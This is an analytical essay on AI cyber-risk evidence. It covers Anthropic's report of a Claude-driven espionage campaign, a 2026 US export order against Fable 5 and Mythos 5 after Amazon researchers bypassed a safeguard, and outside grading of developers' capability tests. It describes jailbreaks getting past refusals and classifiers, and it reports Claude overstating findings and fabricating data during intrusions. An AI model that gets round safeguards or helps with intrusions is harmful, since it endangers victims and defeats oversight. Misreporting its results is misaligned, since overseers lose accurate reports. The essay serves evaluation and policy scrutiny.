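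Even brief human contributions can require skill. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* repeats The Wall Street Journal's examples of what the operators typed, such as telling Claude to continue and asking whether it was sure about something that didn't look right. Knowing when to ask that question may take years of experience.

Klein gave CyberScoop a more useful estimate, saying the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, which at least provides a baseline. By that estimate, the model multiplied the attackers' labour by five if there were two of them, but only doubled it if there were five. Klein did not say how many people ran the campaign, or whether the hypothetical team would have had the usual automated tools.

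### Was the model reliable enough?

In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Tentler asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and hallucinations. The question is fair, but Tentler treats the 90% as a success rate, whereas Anthropic was estimating how much of the work Claude did. A model can do nearly all of the work and still fail against most targets, which is roughly what Anthropic describes.

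Attackers can also tolerate an unreliable model more easily than a software company can. If an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into an organisation, its operators can expect three intrusions from 30 attempts. Ars Technica asked how useful the automation was when it succeeded so rarely, and whether traditional methods would have done better. The answer depends on what the same people would have achieved by hand. If they could have attacked only five organisations in the same time and broken into two, the unreliable agent would still have been an improvement.

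Anthropic admits that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, for example by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic says the attackers therefore had to check all of Claude's results carefully, which is hard to reconcile with human reviews of two to ten minutes. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* suggests that Claude may have hallucinated the stolen information. That goes too far, since Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions, but it does not say how, and it also used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence.

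The admission makes the report somewhat more credible, because a company that only wanted to make its model sound formidable would have little reason to include it. The attack also had precedents. CyberScoop notes that New York University researchers had built a similar framework earlier in 2025 and used it to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The start-up XBOW had topped bug-bounty leaderboards with an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities. Murray found the account unsurprising because many intrusion tasks resemble the programming Claude Code was designed to do.

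Ars Technica also wrote that AI could not yet automate a complex chain of tasks with so little human involvement. That judgement has not held up well, because models have since carried out many linked steps by themselves in AISI's simulated networks and in the break-in at Hugging Face. Those models were newer than any GTG-1002 could have used, so their results don't show what Claude did in September 2025.

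### The comparison with older tools

Other critics accepted that the attack had happened but thought it was nothing new. According to Ars Technica, many researchers compared AI with Metasploit and SEToolkit, long-standing hacking tools that automate parts of an attack. It says these tools were useful but did not meaningfully increase hackers' capabilities or the severity of their attacks, though it gives no data. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence wrote on Mastodon that AI speeds up the work of a tiny fraction of attackers and probably lowers their labour costs, but does not fundamentally change how attacks work.

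Rudis and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to, because lower labour costs are a form of throughput uplift, which can matter a great deal to a state with many targets. The main question is how much of the saving came from Claude. Unlike Metasploit, which runs what its user selects, Claude reportedly chose which tool to run next and interpreted the output. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have handled. She wanted prompts, code samples and accounts of failures. A log of one intrusion, with the victim's details removed, would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

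Products that combine the two approaches already existed. heise mentions Hexstrike, which lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, and says that such software still needs intensive human involvement and expertise. Hexstrike is a better baseline for GTG-1002's framework than Metasploit alone, but nobody has published a comparison.

### Later reports from Anthropic

Anthropic returned to the campaign in June 2026 with *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, in which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. They gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. They argue that the group stood out for how it used an agent to link those techniques, and thereby largely concede Beaumont's point that the techniques were ordinary. The score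 is Anthropic's own assessment of the group's threat profile, Claude's contribution and the impact, so it cannot corroborate the original report.

Guru and colleagues also added a few details, including that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They named no victims and published no technical indicators, and repeated that Anthropic shares such indicators with partners.

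By September Anthropic had changed its practice, but not for GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists server addresses, domains, Telegram group IDs and other indicators for several other groups. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, a US radio station, the report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, which is closer to what Easterly had asked for. The chapter on cyber operations mentions the November 2025 campaign only in passing and gives no indicators for it. A general rule against exposing state operations cannot explain the omission, since Anthropic published such details about a suspected Russian espionage group.

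The September cases are also better evidence about exploit development than anything in the GTG-1002 report. Anthropic describes Chinese-speaking operators who had Claude search the software of network appliances for flaws and then write and test exploits in a loop. One workflow produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month, although Anthropic does not say how many turned out to be real. In another case, a lone French-speaking hacktivist developed an exploit with Claude for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw and used it successfully on at least four websites.

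These cases also don't show how much the operators depended on Claude. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the first group as two Chinese undergraduates, but Anthropic says that only two of the operators were identified as undergraduates. It says that one of those two had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, so that operator was hardly a novice. Anthropic's report defines uplift as the additional harm that AI caused, but Anthropic uses judgement to estimate how much harm there would have been without AI, as it did with Klein's team of ten.

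Anthropic now also treats autonomy and harm as separate questions. It says humans directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found. The share of an attack that AI carries out is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the attack was, although it dominated the coverage of GTG-1002.

### Independent confirmation

Nobody appears to have publicly and independently confirmed the GTG-1002 campaign. MITRE lists it in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's account and adds no forensic evidence. The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page still uses "purported" for the group and "allegedly" for its use of Claude.

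One of the September cases has more outside support. Anthropic says the Russian group took control of hotel Wi-Fi systems to deliver malware to guests, and that Microsoft's threat intelligence team had published a report on the same method in July. Two companies that observe an attack from different positions are much less likely to make the same mistake.

One early objection to Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002 is now weaker. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it strange that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and speculated that they wanted Anthropic to catch them. The September report makes that choice look less unusual, because it describes other suspected espionage groups, some Russian and some Chinese-speaking, that also used Claude. However, all of these cases come from Anthropic.

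The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that the campaign did not happen, because victims of espionage often prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and the authorities, and Klein says partners have received the indicators. Any of those partners could say publicly whether it found matching traces, without naming a victim or publishing the indicators. But to check the 80 to 90% figure, an outside investigator would need Anthropic's logs and a definition of what the percentage measures.

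## The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic shut both down for every user that evening. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the order was the government's first explicit limit on the release of a leading AI model. The only technical evidence that journalists have traced to the government is a report by Amazon researchers. Neither Amazon nor the government has published it, so nearly everyone who argued about the order did so without reading the report.

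### Release and shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners and offered Fable 5 to the public with much stronger ones. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that seem to help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company, the US government, AISI and private testers worked for thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards before release. None of them found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities at once.

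Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got past a safeguard. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. Sources told Herrera and Nolan that the subject came up on a call Jassy already had scheduled with the White House. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) instead reports that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, but what they said is not public.

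A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is-informed" letter, an export-control directive addressed to Anthropic alone. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

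Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Lutnick apparently intended this. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the company would have to withdraw the model, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

### The government's case

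The government published no technical evidence. Anthropic says that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X on June 13.

According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then issued the order "reluctantly". He wanted the order lifted as soon as Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, and denied that it was related to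 the company's earlier disputes with the government. He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, arguing that it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and so could hardly call a way of operating that weapon a minor matter.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could produce the same results. But one official told Axios that the administration does not consider other models a national security threat because they do not surpass the bar that Mythos set. If so, it hardly matters which flaws Amazon's researchers found, because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Anyone who removes those safeguards has Mythos 5, and Amazon had shown that a safeguard could fail.

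This argument also depends on the premise that someone who bypasses the safeguard as Amazon did can reach the capabilities that make Mythos 5 exceptional. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". The official did not say what the NSA had concluded, or whether the proof concerned this premise or only showed that the bypass worked.

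Anthropic also objected that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases if it applied to the whole industry, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. That is an exaggeration if officials apply the standard only to models at Mythos's level or above. The objection is still serious for those models, because nobody knows how to build safeguards that cannot be broken. A rule against any bypass would keep all of them off the market, even if the bypass revealed very little.

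Officials may have had other reasons for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The NSA was reportedly also pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. After officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, Anthropic told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China.

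Such worries would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Vetted partners already had the same model with fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to cut them off, but doubts about the partners themselves could have been. If those doubts were the reason, the public argument over Amazon's report was only about the Fable 5 half of the order.

### The open letter of June 14

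Two days after the order, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories that evening. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reported roughly 100 the next day, and soon afterwards SC Media counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security.

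The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They said that Amazon's technique enabled only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability, and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese open model Kimi 2.7 could do the same work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* reports that the signatories also asked the government to commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks.

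The claim that the models are not uniquely good is hard to reconcile with other evidence, some of it from the letter's own side. Stamos told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a proof of concept (code showing that a flaw can be exploited) into a fully autonomous attack. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and Epoch AI had found that even the older Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only the kind of task in Amazon's report.

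Their letter also says that the order took "the best models away from defenders". Zack Korman, cofounder of an AI security start-up, complained that the letter contradicts itself, and its claims are at least in tension. Defenders lost little if other models are nearly as good, and if they lost a lot, attackers who got past the safeguards might gain a lot too. The signatories could answer that Fable 5 lets defenders do routine work while its safeguards stop anything worse, but that assumes the safeguards work, which was the point in dispute. Korman added that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic gave it only to Glasswing members.

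Almost none of the signatories had read Amazon's report, so their number adds little support to the claim about code review, whatever their interests. They relied on Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security.

### The outside expert who read the report

Moussouris says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report, which Anthropic shared with her privately before the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and on new code with planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues. The researchers got past the refusal and then needed several manual steps to turn the models' output into test scripts. She argues that the models were doing ordinary defensive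 work and that nothing in the report justified an export control.

Her account is the best public evidence of what the report contains. She created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose her to read the report, and she signed the open letter. Her description is specific enough that Amazon or the government could correct any errors, and thezvi wrote a few days later that he had seen nobody call it false or mistaken. Their silence is not strong confirmation, since Amazon says it never discusses the details of its security conversations with governments.

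If she is right about the code, the report contains no evidence that the bypass helps anyone find zero-days. Tests on known or planted flaws can show that a safeguard failed, but they are a poor measure of what a model can discover in software that experts have already searched.

It is less clear what the report shows about exploit development. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic mentioned only that the model had identified a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Moussouris writes of test scripts, and Stamos says that the White House was alarmed by the model's ability to write proofs of concept. All three may be describing the same code, because a script that proves a flaw is real can help a defender or an attacker. But Anthropic's wording suggests that the model wrote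 the code, while Moussouris describes a manual process with several steps. The difference matters for uplift, because a novice might not be able to do the manual part.

Moussouris also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour described in the report, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement. In 2013 it restricted "intrusion software" in language so broad that it also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. That precedent supports her warning about hasty controls, but it is not evidence of how dangerous Fable 5 was.

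### How access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington for talks, which had reached an impasse by June 16. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) noted that the department's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

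Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" in his announcement, which is quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, the term means the danger that a product reaches people who should not have it. Lutnick did not publish the evaluation. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that, in his letter to Anthropic, he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Those commitments included working with the government on protocols for future models and reporting malicious activity.

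The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Moussouris was therefore right that a fix would hinder defenders, although Anthropic doesn't say by how much. She seems to have been wrong that the behaviour could not be fixed, at least for this technique. The 99% figure doesn't cover other techniques that might produce the same behaviour.

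Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but only Anthropic's account of their verdict is public. If the verdict also applied to the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the department had the models taken down.

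The government's reversal is also poor evidence of who was right. It fits Sacks's account, in which Anthropic fixed a serious problem and the government lifted the order as promised, but it would fit equally well if officials had discovered that the problem was trivial and accepted a new classifier as an excuse to lift the order.

### What weaker models could match

Anthropic also published its own comparison on June 30. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. Anthropic tested eight other models on the one vulnerability with exploit code, and all of them, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

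Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it does not say how many attempts each model had, what the prompts were, or whether the weaker models knew where to look. If they did know, the comparison has the same weakness as AISLE's test, which gave small models the relevant code. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a replication, which would require Amazon's report or at least its test code. Moussouris confirms that Amazon's researchers also tested Opus, but she does not give each model's results. CAISI's reported verdict concerned the safeguards, not this comparison.

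The result is still plausible. Known and planted flaws are the easiest for models to find, and the systems in the DARPA competition had together already found most of the planted ones. A false claim would also have been risky, because anyone with Amazon's test code could refute Anthropic fairly easily.

If the comparison is accurate, Fable 5 gave no uplift over other available models in this demonstration. A bypassed Fable 5 might still give uplift on other tasks, because a task that every model can do doesn't show which model is more capable. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, but a demonstration that used only one of Opus 4.6's successes would have made the two models look equal.

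The size of the demonstration matters too. Suppose that a bypassed Fable 5 could exploit 100 particular flaws and that weaker models could exploit only 60 of them. If Amazon had picked one flaw at random, there would be a 60% chance that the weaker models could match the result, even though Fable 5 would be adding 40 exploits. If Amazon had picked ten at random, the chance that weaker models could match all ten would be

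0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

or less than 1%. Matching ten randomly chosen exploits would therefore be good evidence that Fable 5 added little. Amazon's report had only one exploit, and the researchers did not choose their flaws at random from those that matter to attackers.

The same reasoning also weakens the government's case. Haiku 4.5 can match the demonstration, so the demonstration is not evidence that the bypass exposed the capabilities that set Mythos 5 apart. On the public evidence, the bypass might have unlocked everything or almost nothing.

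### How far the bypass reached

Anthropic argues that Amazon's technique unlocked almost nothing. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A user can therefore get past a classifier and still obtain only harmless work. Anthropic says this is what happened with Amazon's technique. A more serious jailbreak would unlock one specific harmful task, and a universal one would unlock a whole class of them.

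This explanation of how the safeguard could fail without much danger is coherent but unproven. Amazon tested the technique inside the margin, so the report could show that it worked there. Someone had to try it on harmful tasks to know that it would fail beyond the margin. Anthropic says that it spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. It gives no results from attempts to use the technique on harder targets.

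thezvi describes the best argument for the government with the image of a bear that gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers. What should worry people is that the bear got out. He thinks this would be a good argument in many AI safety disputes, but not in this one, because in his view nothing got out. He also proposes an experiment to settle it. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People would then try to exploit it using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, without knowing where the flaw was, while others tried with the two weaker models.

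This would be a much better test than Anthropic's comparison because it uses tasks on which the models are known to differ, but it would need more than one piece of software. If the technique failed on all of ten randomly chosen flaws, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26% (with 95% confidence). Thirty failures in thirty attempts would lower that limit to about 10%. The government and Anthropic could have run such a test in private and published only the number of successes, which would not have helped an attacker.

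Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much human effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could obtain the technique. On the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak scores low on the first criterion. Its score on the second, which the government's argument depends on, is unknown. The baseline for the first criterion also moves, because "existing tools" include other AI models.

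### Judging evidence that the government withholds

Officials may have known things about Mythos that the public did not. On June 11 Senator Mark Warner said he had heard from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, that Mythos needed only hours to break into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) contrasts this with a more limited account that an unnamed official gave the Associated Press. According to that official, the model found some vulnerabilities within hours during an authorised test, but did not necessarily exploit them in that time. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* also carries this account.

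Warner was repeating a conversation, and the official was anonymous, so neither account is strong evidence. But they agree that Mythos quickly found flaws in systems the government considers highly secure, which makes the administration's fear of the unrestricted model more understandable. Neither account shows how GPT-5.5 would have done on the same systems, or whether Amazon's technique could unlock those abilities in Fable 5.

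Outsiders therefore have to decide how much credit to give the order itself. It is some evidence of danger, because governments are more likely to act when a danger is real, but how much depends on how often they would act on a false alarm. Suppose a reader initially sees a 20% chance that the bypass exposed Mythos-level capabilities, and believes the government would issue such an order in 90% of cases where that was true. If it would also do so in 5% of false alarms, the reader's estimate should rise to

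(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82%

If it would do so in 30% of false alarms, the estimate should rise only to about 43%.

The process officials used to reach this decision seems likely to produce false alarms fairly often. They acted about a day after Jassy's call, and thezvi suspects that a technical finding lost its meaning as one non-specialist passed it to another. However, the NSA has specialists who could tell a trivial bypass from a serious one. If the NSA examined the report closely and was alarmed, the order deserves more credit, but nobody has said publicly how closely it looked.

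The government had a good reason to withhold part of its evidence, because publishing a working bypass on June 12 would have invited people to use it while Fable 5 was still online or as soon as it returned. That risk does not apply to the number of flaws in the report, whether they were already known, or how other models did on the same code. It is an even weaker reason for withholding details from Anthropic, which had to make the fix. Amazon had sent Anthropic its findings, but Anthropic's statement could say only that the company believed this report was the basis of the order. Moussouris's review has the same limit, since she could not assess what the NSA or the other five companies had told officials.

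CAISI would be the obvious body to publish such figures. In a June 26 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing findings from its tests of leading models. If those reports are correct, the public will have to learn the results of government tests from the companies that made the models, as it did with CAISI's verdict on Fable 5.

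## How outside graders judge developers' safety reports

Most public test results for AI models come from the companies that built them, so outsiders have begun to grade the companies' reports. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who also ran a website tracking AI companies' safety practices, launched a second one analyzing their tests for dangerous capabilities. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he called it "approximately the only analysis" of such tests he knew of. A non-profit now gives the companies letter grades, and a group of researchers has written a checklist of what a report should disclose.

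### Scores without a danger level

In June 2025 Stein-Perlman argued that the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models were safe. The models often did well on the tests, but the companies still concluded that the models were not too dangerous, usually without explaining why such results were reassuring or what result would have changed their minds.

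OpenAI argued that its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities because they did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges and could not solve realistic cyber-range scenarios unless testers gave them solver code. But its Deep Research agent had scored 70% on the professional challenges without using the internet, and OpenAI did not say what score would be high enough to worry about. Readers therefore cannot tell whether 70% is below that level or already above it.

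Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety, but objected that the company had not stated its thresholds, so outsiders could not tell how much higher the scores would have to be to reach them.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 was vaguer. The model solved two of four network challenges, compared with none for Claude Sonnet 3.7. For three cyber ranges, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them. Opus 4 might therefore have passed all three, but Anthropic still said it had ruled out dangerous capabilities.

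Readers of the companies' reports could not tell whether the conclusions followed from the tests. Stein-Perlman thought this part would be easy to fix, since a company that has reached a conclusion presumably knows its reasons and only has to write them down. None of this shows that the models were dangerous. RAND found mostly insignificant uplift in its trial of chatbots at least as new as these models, so the companies may well have been right about novices.

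### What later reports answered

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains summaries of newer reports, which the non-profit's staff prepared for a panel of graders. Five of the nine companies in the index had published a cyber risk assessment for the model that the panel graded:

| Model | Company's conclusion about cyber risk | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Roughly similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities | Comparisons with earlier models |
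| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | High, but below Critical | No working full-chain exploit against hardened real targets |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Past an alert threshold, but below the first danger level | Gains over the previous model were too small |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Moderate risk | No material change to the threat from network break-ins, mass exploitation or fraud |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | No risk level assigned | Similar to other leading models and well below human experts |

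Of the other four developers, Z.ai reported a CyberGym score as a measure of ability but not of risk. The summaries list nothing on cyber risk for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

OpenAI has gone furthest in answering the complaint about its danger level, partly by no longer claiming that its models fall short of High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the model as the company's first general-purpose one with protections for High cyber capability. By the time of GPT-5.5, the professional challenges were saturated, so it no longer mattered whether 70% was too much. OpenAI also explained why it placed GPT-5.5 below Critical more informatively than in its earlier statements, by naming something specific the model could not do. But the index's summary does not specify how many working exploit chains, or of what kind, would have changed the conclusion.

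Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the danger level, so readers can see that Gemini 3.1 Pro came close enough to trigger a warning. The Future of Life Institute still recommends that the company make its thresholds measurable.

Anthropic has answered the complaint about vagueness but not the one about a danger level. It reported that Opus 4.7 scored 96% on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and gained partial control in the Firefox test more than twice as often as Opus 4.6. AISI found that the model completed about five hours' worth of human work in a cyber range that would take a person more than ten hours. But the index marks a decision under Anthropic's safety framework as "not applicable" to cyber. Anthropic instead judged Opus 4.7 by its similarity to Opus 4.6, which reassures only readers who already believe that Opus 4.6 was safe.

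According to the index's summary, Meta calls the risk moderate because the model does not materially change the threat. As summarised, that reason nearly restates the conclusion, and a company that gives it still has to explain how it knows the model has no material effect.

Four companies had already changed their position on biology in 2025, Stein-Perlman writes in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. They stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological capabilities and argued instead that their safeguards would prevent misuse. This claim needs different evidence, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed for cyber. Once a company concedes that a model is dangerous without its safeguards, the strength of those safeguards becomes more important and a low benchmark score less so.

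### Weak elicitation

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies' tests underestimated their models. A model may fail because the testers left out a useful tool, or because it stopped too early or put the answer in the wrong format. Users can often fix these problems, so the failure shows little about what the model could do for them.

His clearest figures come from tests of AI research skills, not hacking. On part of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, only 0.03 above the 0.21 it got for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, which was 0.30 above Anthropic's score for the same model and a difference ten times as large. A reader who compared only Anthropic's two scores would have seen slow progress at a low level and missed how much the results depended on who ran the tests.

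Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so some of the gap may come from differences in scoring. But readers cannot tell from that warning which score better reflects what the model can do.

In the other example, Google DeepMind recalculated one of its own scores. It had reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test, and the score rose to about 0.72 when it gave the model credit for several attempts. A change that large is possible when a model usually fails but occasionally does very well. For example, five hypothetical attempts scoring 0, 0, 0, 0.03 and 0.72 would average 0.15, with a best score of 0.72.

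The best score matters more than the average if the user can recognise the best attempt. Exploit developers often can, because they can run each exploit on their own copy of the software and keep the one that works. A company that reports only the average may therefore greatly understate how much its model helps them. OpenAI and Anthropic were also giving models a single attempt at AI research tasks, although Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten.

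Weak elicitation, like a tight token limit, undermines a reassuring claim but not a warning. To show that a model is below a threshold, a company needs

measured score + possible gain from better elicitation < threshold

Suppose the threshold on the RE-Bench tasks were 0.5. Sonnet 3.7's score of 0.24 would look comfortably safe, but adding the 0.30 that separated METR's result from Anthropic's would bring it to 0.54. Anthropic would have to show that the possible gain was smaller than 0.26, which it could do only by trying hard to raise the score or by letting someone else try.

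Stein-Perlman went too far when he concluded that models' true capabilities were generally substantially stronger than reported. He admitted cherry-picking the examples, because the companies did not publish enough for a systematic analysis. Two cases show that the error can be large, but not how large it usually is or whether it was as large in cyber tests. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a follow-up on a later OpenAI product, repeats the complaint, calling the elicitation "dubious".

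Later reports describe elicitation in more detail. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed the tools available in its cyber tests and gave outside researchers a version that refused less often. Meta reported results for up to 30 attempts per Cybench challenge. For Gemini, Google DeepMind described a custom program that makes the model plan in stages and lets it run commands on Linux and Windows. According to the index's summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cyber tests in Deep Think mode, which gives it more computing power to reason with. This result has not been explained. Longer reasoning could have used up a fixed budget faster, or the tools may not have suited the mode.

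The details for Opus 4.7 suggest that Anthropic elicited its cyber skills less thoroughly than its biological ones. Most of the biological tests used extended thinking, and some used a "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests. The cyber tests ran at default effort without extended thinking, though the model could use a tool for reasoning between steps. The index mentions no helpful-only version for these tests. Anthropic had also experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. Using the same settings for every model makes comparisons fairer, but a test at default settings cannot show whether such training removes a skill or only makes it harder to bring out. The difference matters if an attacker is willing to spend longer on prompts and tools than Anthropic did.

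### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Summer 2026 edition of the index, the fourth, was published in July and grades nine companies in six domains, using evidence collected up to June 3. The seven panelists include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who was a founding research director at AISI; and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each panelist graded only the domains relevant to their expertise, and the published grade is the average of their grades.

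The domain that matters most for claims about exploits is Risk Assessment, which has six indicators:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- elicitation in those tests
- human uplift trials
- independent review of the company's own tests
- testing by outsiders before release
- rewards for people who report ways to make a model misbehave

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Meta received a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four developers an F. On the grading scale, a C means partial assessments with uneven validity or elicitation and little outside input, while a B requires robust assessments. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI leads the domain because its tests are broader and it uses a wider range of outside testers, though not by enough to earn a higher grade.

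The panel's criticisms are more useful than its letter grades. No company reported a human uplift trial for the model under review. The earlier trials in the summaries were in biology, such as one in which PhD-level experts worked out how to reconstruct a virus with help from Claude. AISI, not a developer, commissioned RAND's trial of hacking uplift. The evidence given to the panel also does not mention any company hiring an outsider to check whether its own tests of the model under review were accurate and its interpretation of them justified.

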